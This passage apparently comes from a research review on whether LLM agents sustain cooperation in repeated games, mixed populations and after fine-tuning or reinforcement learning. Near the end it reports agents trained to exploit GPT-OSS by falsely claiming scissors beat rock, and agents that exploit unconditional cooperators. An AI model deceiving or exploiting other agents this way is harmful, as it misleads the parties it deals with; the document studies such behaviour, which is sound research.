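The models in their experiment date from 2023 to 2025, and a model from late 2026 may respond differently. A smaller version of the experiment would be enough to test a newer model. It could use histories of 2, 10 and 80 rounds, with and without reasoning, and run ten 200-round games for each combination, for a total of 24,000 decisions by the two players. The builder should plot cooperation against the round number for each game separately, because an average of 50% can mean that the agents cooperated half the time in every game, or that they cooperated fully in five games and never recovered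 from an early defection in the other five.

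## Mixed groups, changing partners and evolving populations

Liu and colleagues ran their long games between copies of one model with one prompt, except in the groups that mixed short and long memories. Copies share a disposition, so an agent that does well with its own copy may never have met a partner that tries to exploit it. Once deployed, it will meet agents that other people built, possibly a new one every round. If another type of agent earns more, owners may switch to that type.

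The ten-round totals from the scripted games show how much this can matter. An agent that always cooperates and a tit-for-tat agent each earn 30 points when paired with a copy of themselves, but their results differ in a mixed population. Suppose agents meet at random in a population where a share p follows one of these rules and everyone else always defects. Unconditional cooperators average 30p points and the defectors around them average 50p + 10(1 − p), which is higher whatever p is. Tit-for-tat agents average 30p + 9(1 − p), and the defectors around them average 14p + 10(1 − p), so tit-for-tat earns more once p exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. If owners copy whichever rule earns most, unconditional cooperation dies out, while tit-for-tat can spread from a small minority.

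Tit-for-tat does well only because the same two agents stay together for ten rounds. If partners changed every round and nobody could see past moves, defectors would collect 5 points from each new tit-for-tat partner and never face retaliation.

Agents may also cooperate because they think their partner is like them. If two agents are certain to make the same choice, the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, so both should cooperate. Tewolde describes a follow-up experiment, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, in which models received a score for how similar their partner was to them. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it made little difference whether the score was arbitrary or based on a meaningful comparison. The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. An agent that cooperates for this reason could do well in self-play and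 then cooperate with a stranger that doesn't intend to cooperate back.

### Changing the rules instead of the agents

Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to test mixed groups of models. They had six models play every possible match-up in four social dilemmas. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral labels, and ran every combination three times, for more than 50,000 decisions.

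Of the six models, only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated much in single rounds. It cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four rule changes, which they call mechanisms.

In the repeated game, the same agents play 15 rounds and can see the previous three. Each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, to match the stated chance of another round.

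In the reputation setup, an agent gets a new random partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own games, and so on.

With mediation, an agent can let a mediator, whose plan is public, choose its move. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent whose partner delegates earns 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, the agent earns the same by delegating as by defecting. A selfish agent therefore loses nothing by delegating, even if it is impatient and doesn't trust its partner.

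A contract sets payments between the players based on their moves. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

Under mediation and contracts, the agents write the proposals themselves, vote on them, and then decide whether to use the winning one. The table gives average scores across the four games, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

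| Rules | Six models in equal numbers | After selection for higher earnings |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The gap between repetition and mediation is smaller than the uncertainty the paper reports for repetition (0.14), so their order could easily change. Tewolde also cautions that the experiment compares one or two versions of each mechanism, and other versions might rank differently.

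Mediation and contracts worked much better for some models than for others. With mediation, Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.76 and 0.87, while Qwen scored 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable." With contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice. The average can therefore be high even when the division is very uneven, as it could be in the nine-agent apple game.

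### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

One problem with reputation is that a record of moves leaves out the reasons for them. Suppose agent A defects against B because B has been exploiting others. The next partner, C, sees only that A defected. C may then defect against A, which worsens C's own record. The fuller record should solve this problem by showing C what B had done, but the models cooperated less when given it, perhaps because they had more information to interpret.

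The models also failed to reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and they defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected. An agent gains little from a good record if it is treated no better than a newcomer. Tewolde suggests the agents may have needed a shared norm for judging each other's records, but the experiment gave them no way to agree on one.

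More patience seems unlikely to fix this. In prisoner's dilemma games with reputation, models cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In games with repetition, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference. This doesn't show that the models ignored it, because all the tested values were above 0.5, the chance a selfish player needs to have reason to cooperate with a partner who retaliates.

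### What selection did to the six models

To simulate owners switching to models that earn more, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of all six and repeatedly increased the share of the models earning more against the current population. After 1,000 steps, the populations with repetition, mediation or contracts reached almost full cooperation. Without any mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated.

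A model's success also depended on which other agents were present. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was the second-best earner at the start and the second-worst at the end.

The near-perfect scores are encouraging, but the simulation included only six models, and their behaviour didn't change. A real population would also gain new agents, and people might build some of them to exploit the existing ones. Tewolde and colleagues leave testing agents with special training or added software to future work.

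### Who would enforce the rules?

Tewolde and colleagues use these results to argue for working on the rules before dispositions. A cooperative disposition depends on whoever deploys the agent, and they have a reason to remove it if it makes the agent give up points for others. Good rules avoid this problem because they make cooperation the best choice for a selfish agent.

But somebody has to enforce those rules. The contract in the example works only if the defector pays the 2 points. A mediator has to follow its published plan, and a reputation system needs accurate records. In CoopEval, the experimenters' software enforced all of this. Agents from different companies, possibly in different countries, may have no such enforcer, and Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that payments between players are often impossible.

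Agents may also fail to adopt enforceable rules. If every agent rejects the contract and defects, no agent gains by being the only one to accept it, so universal defection is still an equilibrium.

Repeated play, by contrast, needs no outside authority because partners enforce cooperation themselves by retaliating. This requires partners to meet again and respond to what happened before. If an agent will work on a platform with enforceable payments, its builder should therefore first check that the agent can understand and propose a good contract. Without such a platform, it matters much more whether the agent is a conditional cooperator.

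### Which attitudes spread when agents copy success

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied selection among attitudes within one model. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-4o then turned each written strategy into a short program.

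Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude by each of three methods: writing from a direct description of the game, writing that way and then criticising and revising the result, and starting from a realistic scenario such as a trade negotiation. The neutral and cooperative strategies were much alike, usually opening with cooperation and then playing something close to tit-for-tat.

The simulation, called a Moran process, starts with 12 agents. In each step:

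1. Every agent plays 1,000 rounds against every other, using a random strategy from its attitude's set.
2. The program picks one agent to copy. An agent with twice the points is twice as likely to be picked.
3. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, with equal chances for all.

The steps repeat until every agent has the same attitude. If agents earned the same whatever their attitude, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population.

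These are the average points per round for GPT-4o's strategies from the direct description.

| Agent's attitude | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

Suppose there are four agents of each kind. An aggressive agent plays three aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral opponents, so it scores 3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.83. A cooperative agent scores 27.16 and a neutral one 27.13. The twelve scores add up to about 308.5, so the chance of copying an aggressive agent is 4 × 22.83/308.5, or 29.6%.

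The chance of removing an aggressive agent is 1/3. The number of aggressive agents therefore has a 23.5% chance of falling by one (0.704 × 1/3) and a 19.7% chance of rising by one (0.296 × 2/3). Otherwise it stays the same. A single step is mostly luck, but the small disadvantage adds up over many steps. Aggressive agents took over in 14 of 100 runs, compared with the 33% expected from luck alone.

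The result depends heavily on the starting mix. With eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other kinds, the same calculation gives all three attitudes about 21.4 points. The cooperative agents meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose to the aggressive ones. Aggression took over in 66% of those runs, almost exactly its starting share of 67%.

### Four newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the simulation with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table shows how often aggression took over, in percent. Each cell lists, in order, the results for strategies written from a direct description, from a realistic scenario and after self-criticism. In the games with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

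| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from luck alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 14, 13, 19 | 16, 23, 28 | 66, 35, 49 | 59, 60, 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4, 14, 16 | 15, 17, 37 | 36, 41, 50 | 41, 61, 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 12, 4 | 14, 31, 25 | 22, 46, 28 | 52, 66, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 5, 23 | 24, 28, 29 | 12, 32, 59 | 60, 64, 62 |
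| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 24, 21 | 20, 40, 36 | 24, 65, 56 | 61, 77, 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 19, 27 | 31, 36, 32 | 36, 60, 62 | 63, 70, 66 |

Without noise, aggression never did better than chance for any model. For most models, the cooperative and neutral attitudes split the remaining runs fairly evenly, as expected given how similarly they play. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies favoured cooperation most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies spread most easily under the worst conditions.

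Noise helped aggression in nearly every case. When each player has a 10% chance of error, at least one move goes wrong in 19% of rounds, and strategies close to tit-for-tat retaliate after each accident. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round with each other without noise, but only 2.07 with it. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also hides aggression, since a victim can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. Tests of whether an agent can sustain cooperation should therefore include occasional random errors.

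Self-criticism usually made aggression more likely to take over because the revised aggressive strategies earned more, partly by cooperating more. When two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's directly written aggressive strategies played each other, they averaged 1.00 points each per round, the score for constant mutual defection. After self-criticism, they averaged 2.43. A population of these revised strategies keeps most of the benefit of cooperation, even though it is labelled aggressive. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies from realistic scenarios averaged only 1.29, so a takeover by them would be much more damaging.

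Zúñiga Bolívar's results are less certain than 500 runs per condition might suggest, because all the runs draw on the same 25 strategies per attitude. More runs reduce only the effect of luck in the simulation. Each model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so differences between models may partly reflect programming ability. The paper also reports its sample size inconsistently. Its 48 conditions with 500 runs each make 24,000 runs, but the conclusion gives 4,800.

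A more basic limit of the method for studying deployed agents is that a program applies the same rule in round 1,000 as in round 1, so it can't reproduce the decline that Liu and colleagues found when models chose each move from a long history. But a builder can read and test the whole strategy before using it.

Each simulated population also came from a single model. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), has the same limitation, and they note that mixed populations are far more likely in practice.

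### Selfishness spreads in larger groups

In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against a partner that betrayed it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and found that this is much harder in a large group. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies under instructions to be either collective or selfish. The games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

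The three games were a public goods game, a shared-resource game and a collective risk game. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and each contributor gives up 1 point.

The simulation had 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. After playing, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. Users were only slightly more likely to copy someone who had done better. They copied someone with an equal score 50% of the time, and someone ahead by a fifth of the possible range 55% of the time. The table shows the average over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst total the group could earn and 100% at the best.

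| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Part of the reason is that contributors get back less of what they put in as the group grows. In the public goods game, the pool doubles and everyone shares it equally, so a contributed point returns half a point to the contributor in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. One player's defection is also barely visible among 63 others, so conditional strategies have little to respond to.

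Small groups help cooperation in another way, because some of them contain only collective users. If half the population is collective, 1 in 16 random groups of four is all-collective, compared with almost none of the groups of 64. All-collective groups earn a lot, and other users then copy their members.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results seem to conflict with the success of cooperation in the 12-agent simulation, and leaves open whether group size or the copying rule explains the difference. Willis and colleagues used the same copying rule for both group sizes, so size matters. The 12-agent simulation also used only two-player games, where retaliation is easiest.

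GPT-5.4 Mini shows that a model's general reputation for cooperativeness is a poor guide to which of its strategies will spread. Its cooperative strategies did very well in the two-player simulation, but in groups of 64 its selfish strategies became the most common type, with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

A cooperative instruction can also stop working as the group grows, even if every agent has it. Groups of four Gemini agents managed the shared resource well with any mixture of attitudes, but a group of 64 collective Gemini agents reached only half the possible welfare. In the collective risk game, groups with too many collective agents did worse than evenly mixed ones because they contributed more than the threshold required. A builder should test a prosocial prompt at roughly the group size the agent will face. Willis and colleagues leave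 to future work whether prosocial training or default prompts would change which attitudes spread.

### A human-looking average from unlike individuals

Simulated partners are useful for testing only if they behave enough like real ones. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) checked this against an earlier experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma on a network. In one version, 625 players on a grid had four neighbours each on average. In the other, 604 players had between two and 16 neighbours. Each round, a player chose one move for all its neighbours. Per neighbour, a player earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for betraying a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

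They first ran nine open-weight models on the grid and picked the one whose average cooperation came closest to the human data, a Llama 4 model. Some of the agreement in the averages therefore comes from this choice. As with people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and it reached similar levels on both networks. The table shows the average cooperation rate ± one standard deviation across individuals.

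| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% ± 17 | 29% ± 7 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 41% ± 16 | 31% ± 15 |
| Grid, neighbours change every round | 29% ± 21 | 24% ± 5 |
| Uneven network, neighbours change every round | 32% ± 21 | 36% ± 9 |

Changing neighbours lowered human cooperation on both networks. It lowered the agents' cooperation on the grid but raised it on the uneven network, so this model would be a poor guide to how people respond when their partners change.

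The agents also differed from one another less than people did, especially when neighbours changed. A test population of near-identical agents therefore contains few of the persistent defectors and generous cooperators that an agent would meet among people. An agent could look safe in such a test only because no partner tried to exploit it.

The agents differed most from humans in how they responded to their neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given how many neighbours had just cooperated and what the player had just done. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the agents' probabilities were typically about 40 percentage points away from the human ones when the player had just cooperated, and 24 points when it had just defected.

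Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the first error to about 26 points. This made the population more varied but didn't make it respond as humans do. Changing how forgiving one agent is could therefore produce quite different reactions in simulated and human populations, even if both start with the same average cooperation rate.

### Teams with a rival

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested the theory that people cooperate more when they meet repeatedly and their groups compete than when only one of these conditions holds. They used three small open models, with six copies of the same model in each tournament. Players could leave a match early and move on to the next opponent.

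In the first condition, all six played each other as individuals. In the second, two teams of three played only against the rival team. In the third, the teams remained, but everyone played both teammates and rivals. Each condition ran five times per model.

| Model | Individuals | Rival team only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
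| Cogito-14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third condition, as the theory predicts. Cogito did not, and it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

The rise for Qwen and Phi-4 may have little to do with competition, because the conditions also gave the agents different goals. Individuals had to maximise their own score, while agents in the third condition had to aim for both the highest personal score and the highest team score. Two teammates who cooperate add 6 points to the team's total, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so the team goal directly favours cooperating with teammates.

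Only the third condition combined this goal with matches between teammates, which made up six of its 15 matches. If Phi-4 agents had cooperated with rivals in 13% of rounds, as in the second condition, and with teammates in 88%, their overall rate would have been 43%, as it was, assuming matches of equal length. Tonini and Galke report that cooperation was higher within teams than between them.

In the same study, Qwen and Phi-4 were also more likely to open with cooperation in the third condition, when the prompt still hid who the opponent was. The paper calls this one-shot cooperation, but the match could continue after the first move, so a selfish player might also cooperate at first. An unknown opponent also had a two-in-five chance of being a teammate. A useful control would give agents the same team goal and teammates but no rival team. If cooperation rose just as much, the rivalry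 would not be the cause.

### Steered agents in mixed company

None of these population studies used steering vectors; the researchers changed the prompts, the models or the rules instead. Nguyen and colleagues mixed far-sighted and selfish agents in the apple game, but they used the long-term prompt there rather than the vector. Ong and colleagues came closer with ten-round games between agents steered on different personality traits, though those agents had little time to discover and exploit each other's weaknesses. This evidence therefore leaves open whether a steered agent would stay cooperative, and earn enough for its owner to keep it, among unsteered agents that adapt to it.

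A builder can begin to answer this with four averages: what a steered agent earns with another steered agent (SS) and with an unsteered one (SU), and what an unsteered agent earns with a steered one (US) and with another unsteered one (UU). If a share p of the population is steered and agents meet at random in pairs, the steered agents earn more when

p(SS − US) > (1 − p)(UU − SU).

Suppose the averages per round are 2.9 for SS, 1.2 for SU, 2.2 for US and 1.3 for UU (made-up figures). The condition becomes 0.7p > 0.1(1 − p), so each owner does better with the vector once more than one agent in eight is steered, and better without it below that share. If the unsteered agents learn to exploit the steered ones and US rises to 3.2, each owner does better without the vector, however many agents are steered.

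The experiment should therefore measure the four averages late as well as early. Before each new game, the unsteered agents could read transcripts of their earlier games with the steered agent, which would give them a chance to adapt. If US keeps rising from game to game while SU falls, the steered agent is becoming easier to exploit, and a score from the first few games would be too optimistic.

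## Training the disposition into the model's weights

A builder who steers an agent with a prompt or a vector has to supply it on every run, and either can fail. For example, a change of layout can undo a prompt's effect, and strong steering with a vector can damage the agent's text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which stay the same under every prompt, although a prompt can still weaken the effect.

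LoRA limits the computing resources this training needs. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices, and training changes only B and A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many. The training then fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), and the builder can undo it by leaving out BA if a copy of the original W still exists.

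The builder also needs either example texts or a program that scores the model's moves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the texts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own moves, the program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring moves more likely.

### Copying forward-looking reasoning

Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to find out whether forward-looking reasoning prevents the decline of cooperation under long histories or merely accompanies cooperation. They chose Mistral-7B, which had cooperated less with longer histories in all four of their games, and prepared the examples as follows:

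1. They collected written reasoning from six models playing the three-player public goods game and kept texts with words such as "future," "signal" and "mutual benefit." This removed about 28% of the texts.
2. They drew 12,000 of the remaining texts and had Llama-3.3-70B score each from 0 to 10 on how forward-looking, how coherent and how specific about the game's history it was. Requiring at least 9, 9 and 7 left 5,124.
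3. They counted words from two lists and kept the 4,285 texts with more forward-looking than reactive words.
4. They allowed at most three texts with the same first 50 characters, which left 1,843.
5. They trained Mistral on 1,751 of these, going through them three times, and used the other 92 to monitor the training.

None of these steps selected texts by their final move, but 98% of the texts that passed the style filter ended in a contribution. One likely reason is that thinking about later rounds favours contributing when partners may reciprocate. Another is that a model is more likely to use phrases like "mutual benefit" when its group is already cooperating.

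If the 98% figure holds for the final set, only about 35 of the 1,751 training texts end in defection, so Mistral could have learned to contribute without learning to look ahead. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by style reduces this possibility but doesn't remove it. A useful control would be a second model trained on texts that also end in contributions but contain little forward-looking reasoning.

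The table shows cooperation rates, in percent, with 2 and with 80 visible rounds. Only the public goods game appeared in the training.

| Game | Original, 2 rounds | Tuned, 2 rounds | Original, 80 rounds | Tuned, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100.0 |

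In two of these games, a one-line change to the prompt works as well as fine-tuning. With 80 visible rounds, the original Mistral cooperated fully in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma when told to output only its move. It fell well short of full cooperation in the other two games, so fine-tuning adds the most there.

### Did the reasoning transfer, or only a label?

The improvement in the three untrained games could mean that Mistral learned a general way of reasoning. But the cooperative move is labelled A0 in both the public goods game and the trust game, so a model that had only learned to prefer A0 would also cooperate in the trust game.

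The traveler's dilemma is a better test because A0 is the lowest claim there and A3 is the cooperative one. A preference for A0 would have reduced cooperation, but cooperation rose from 16.6% to 95.9% with 80 visible rounds. So the training probably changed more than the model's preference for one label.

That game also produced the only failures. With 5, 20 and 40 visible rounds, between 12% and 25% of the runs collapsed into undercutting. Cooperation with 20 rounds averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 45 points, which is consistent with six runs of almost full cooperation and two of almost none. Liu and colleagues don't explain the collapses. The lowest claim is labelled A0, which meant cooperation in training, so a leftover tendency to choose A0 may have contributed. Relabelling the claims would test this. The better average with 80 rounds doesn't show that long histories are safer,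 because even if one run in eight collapses on average, eight runs have a 34% chance of including no collapse.

The fine-tuning did little damage to Mistral's other abilities. Its score rose from 33.0% to 35.4% on a test of mathematical word problems and fell from 48.9% to 48.2% on trivia questions. On two programming tests, it fell from 34.2% to 33.8% and from 2.4% to 1.8%. The second programming test is weak evidence, because the original model could solve hardly any of the problems. Such tests would reveal general damage, but not whether the model had become too trusting in, say, a negotiation.

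### Foresight or unconditional cooperation

Liu and colleagues report the tuned model's results only for games between copies of the model. Near-total cooperation in those games doesn't show whether the model is forward-looking or cooperates unconditionally, because two tit-for-tat players also cooperate in every round. Games against a constant defector would help tell the two apart, because a forward-looking agent should soon stop cooperating, while an unconditional cooperator would continue.

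The collapsed runs are weak evidence that the tuned model responds to what others do, at least in the traveler's dilemma. But its cooperation in the trust game rose with the number of visible rounds, which could also happen if the model simply continues whatever pattern it is shown. In that case, it would cooperate reliably with a copy of itself and might stop after enough defections, without weighing any future payoff.

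A few games against an always-defect script would show whether the model is exploitable. Games in which the prompt makes clear that neither player can see past moves would help test whether the model cooperates because of foresight, since a tuned model that still cooperates there must be doing so for some reason other than later payoffs. The published results for the tuned model cover only games with at least two visible rounds. Liu and colleagues present the fine-tuning as a test of their explanation, not as a solution, and a builder should treat it the same way until someone runs these games.

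### Rewarding moral conduct

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning on Gemma-2-2B, a very small model. It played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed only the previous round, called the moves "action1" and "action2," and asked for the highest possible score. They compared four rewards:

- The game reward is the agent's own points in the round.
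- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points.
- The deontological reward, named after the branch of ethics concerned with rules, is −3 if the agent defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- The combined reward is the agent's own points, minus 3 for breaking the same rule.

The utilitarian reward sets w, the weight on the partner's points in the earlier arithmetic, to 1. Under this reward, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. It raises the two players' total from 4 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 4 against a defector, so the reward gives the agent no reason to retaliate within a round.

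The combined reward can distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, but the deontological reward can't, since both strategies always keep the rule. Under the combined reward, defecting always earns the agent one extra point in the round. The penalty of 3 outweighs that point after the partner has cooperated, but there is no penalty after the partner has defected, so defecting is then better. An agent that considers only the current round would therefore play tit-for-tat.

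The main training partner was a tit-for-tat script. In other runs, two models trained against each other. Each run had 1,000 updates. Against the script, each update used five moves, so a run took only about 5,000 moves and one GPU.

With the game reward, the agent learned to defect against tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium strategy, but with these payoffs, a selfish player with a discount factor above 1/3 does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat. The agent probably learned the short-sighted strategy because each reward covered only one round. Training a patient agent requires a reward that also counts later outcomes.

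Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents trained against the script against a partner that moved at random, using the new action labels "action3" and "action4." The agent with the deontological reward almost never defected after its partner had cooperated and mostly defected after its partner had defected. This is much like tit-for-tat, although its reward never required retaliation. The utilitarian agent cooperated regardless of its partner's last move, so a partner that always defected would earn 4 points a round while the agent earned nothing. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that earlier research also found that ethical constraints can make models both more cooperative and easier to exploit.

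Playing against a random partner shows how an agent reacts to each kind of move, but it is a mild test of exploitability because the partner doesn't look for weaknesses.

### Learning a move instead of a goal

The same agents also played four other two-move games. In the most informative one, each player gets 4 points if both choose "defect," 1 if both choose "cooperate," and nothing if they choose differently. The total is highest when both defect. The utilitarian agent almost always cooperated anyway, so it had learned the move its reward favoured in training rather than the goal of maximising the total.

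The deontological rule seemed to transfer better, since the agent rarely defected against a cooperator in any of the games. But this is limited evidence, because an agent that always cooperates also follows the rule, and the utilitarian agent did about equally well on this measure.

The labels may also have helped. The cooperative move had the lower-numbered label in both training ("action1") and the test ("action3"). When Tennant and colleagues kept the old labels but swapped their meanings, the agents' behaviour changed. A stricter test would make "action4" the cooperative move. *MoralReason* (2025), a study of moral reasoning in language-model agents, also argues that the training and test games are too similar to show that the agents generalise.

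Some of the learned behaviour tended to carry over to unrelated prompts that used the training labels but contained no payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous action. A builder should therefore avoid training on labels that the agent will see elsewhere with a different meaning.

Tennant and colleagues also trained agents on the game reward for 500 updates and then on a moral reward for another 500. In the later tests, these agents played much like those trained only on the moral reward. This method can help correct a selfish agent, but it also shows that further training can override a disposition in the weights.

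### A reward rule for reciprocity

Training can remove cooperation as well as add it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves, rewarding each player for its own points. All of them ended up near the payoff that players get when both act greedily. In one game, the agents honestly told each other how much they valued some coins, and then each demanded all of them.

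The remedy in that study is Advantage Alignment, which earlier researchers developed for small networks. An advantage is the amount by which a player's discounted earnings from a given round onward exceed its average in comparable games. If a player earns 30, 20 and 10 in three games with the same random setup, its advantage in the first game is 30 minus the average of the other two, or 15.

Ordinary training gives each move credit equal to the agent's own advantage, A. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the partner's advantage, B. The credit for the move in round t is

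A(t) + βγ · B(t) · [γA(t−1) + γ²A(t−2) + …],

where γ is the discount factor and β sets how much the extra term matters. The bracket summarises how well the agent has been doing, with more weight on recent rounds. Training makes moves with positive credit more likely.

The settings for the prisoner's dilemma are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose cooperating in round 2 has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in round 1 was +2, the bracket is 1.8 and the credit is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1.8, or 1.43, so training reinforces cooperation after a good round. If its advantage in round 1 was −2, the credit is −3.43, so training discourages cooperation after a bad round.

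With β at zero, the agents became greedy in every run. A large β causes a different problem. The extra term is also positive when both of its factors are negative, and agents can then increase it by doing badly themselves.

Piche and colleagues trained eight Qwen2.5-7B agents for each of three ten-round games. Each agent played half its training games against its current self and half against older versions. The older versions mattered most in a splitting game without messages, where agents trained without them became greedy.

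### Results against greedy and learning opponents

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents generally cooperated with copies of themselves and with an unconditional cooperator. Against a constant defector, they typically lost the first round and then defected.

In the other two games, players divide items they value differently. In Trust-and-Split, each of ten coins is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and hidden rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values them more. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both demand all ten, they get five each and score 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less asks for none, the other gets 100 points, an average of 50. The favourable role changes over the rounds, so both gain from taking turns. In Split No-Comm, there are three kinds of items with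 publicly known values, and the players can't exchange messages.

The table gives average points per round, with the first-named player's points first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
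| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Against a greedy partner, the trained agents earned almost as much as a greedy agent would have, and far more than an unconditional cooperator did. But when they played with the unconditional cooperator, they earned more than it did. An agent that resists exploitation may therefore still exploit others.

These averages include failed runs, since two of the eight agents in each of the two splitting games had become greedy. If those two treated the cooperator the same way the greedy agents in the table did, the other six averaged about 131 points to the cooperator's 114 in Split No-Comm, and about 43 to the cooperator's 44 in Trust-and-Split. On that assumption, the successful agents took advantage of the cooperator only in Split No-Comm.

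In the most demanding test, Piche and colleagues froze the trained agents and trained new ones against them in Trust-and-Split, rewarding the new agents only for their own points. The new agents learned to cooperate because they found no strategy that earned them more points. New agents trained against GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it after about 50 updates. One trick was to claim that scissors beat rock and that they therefore valued the coins more, which GPT-OSS accepted.

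The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-OSS, which had no training in this game. A failed search also doesn't prove that no weakness exists, and Piche and colleagues don't claim a worst-case guarantee. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a test against a fixed script, because the opponent had an incentive to find a weakness and many chances to do so.

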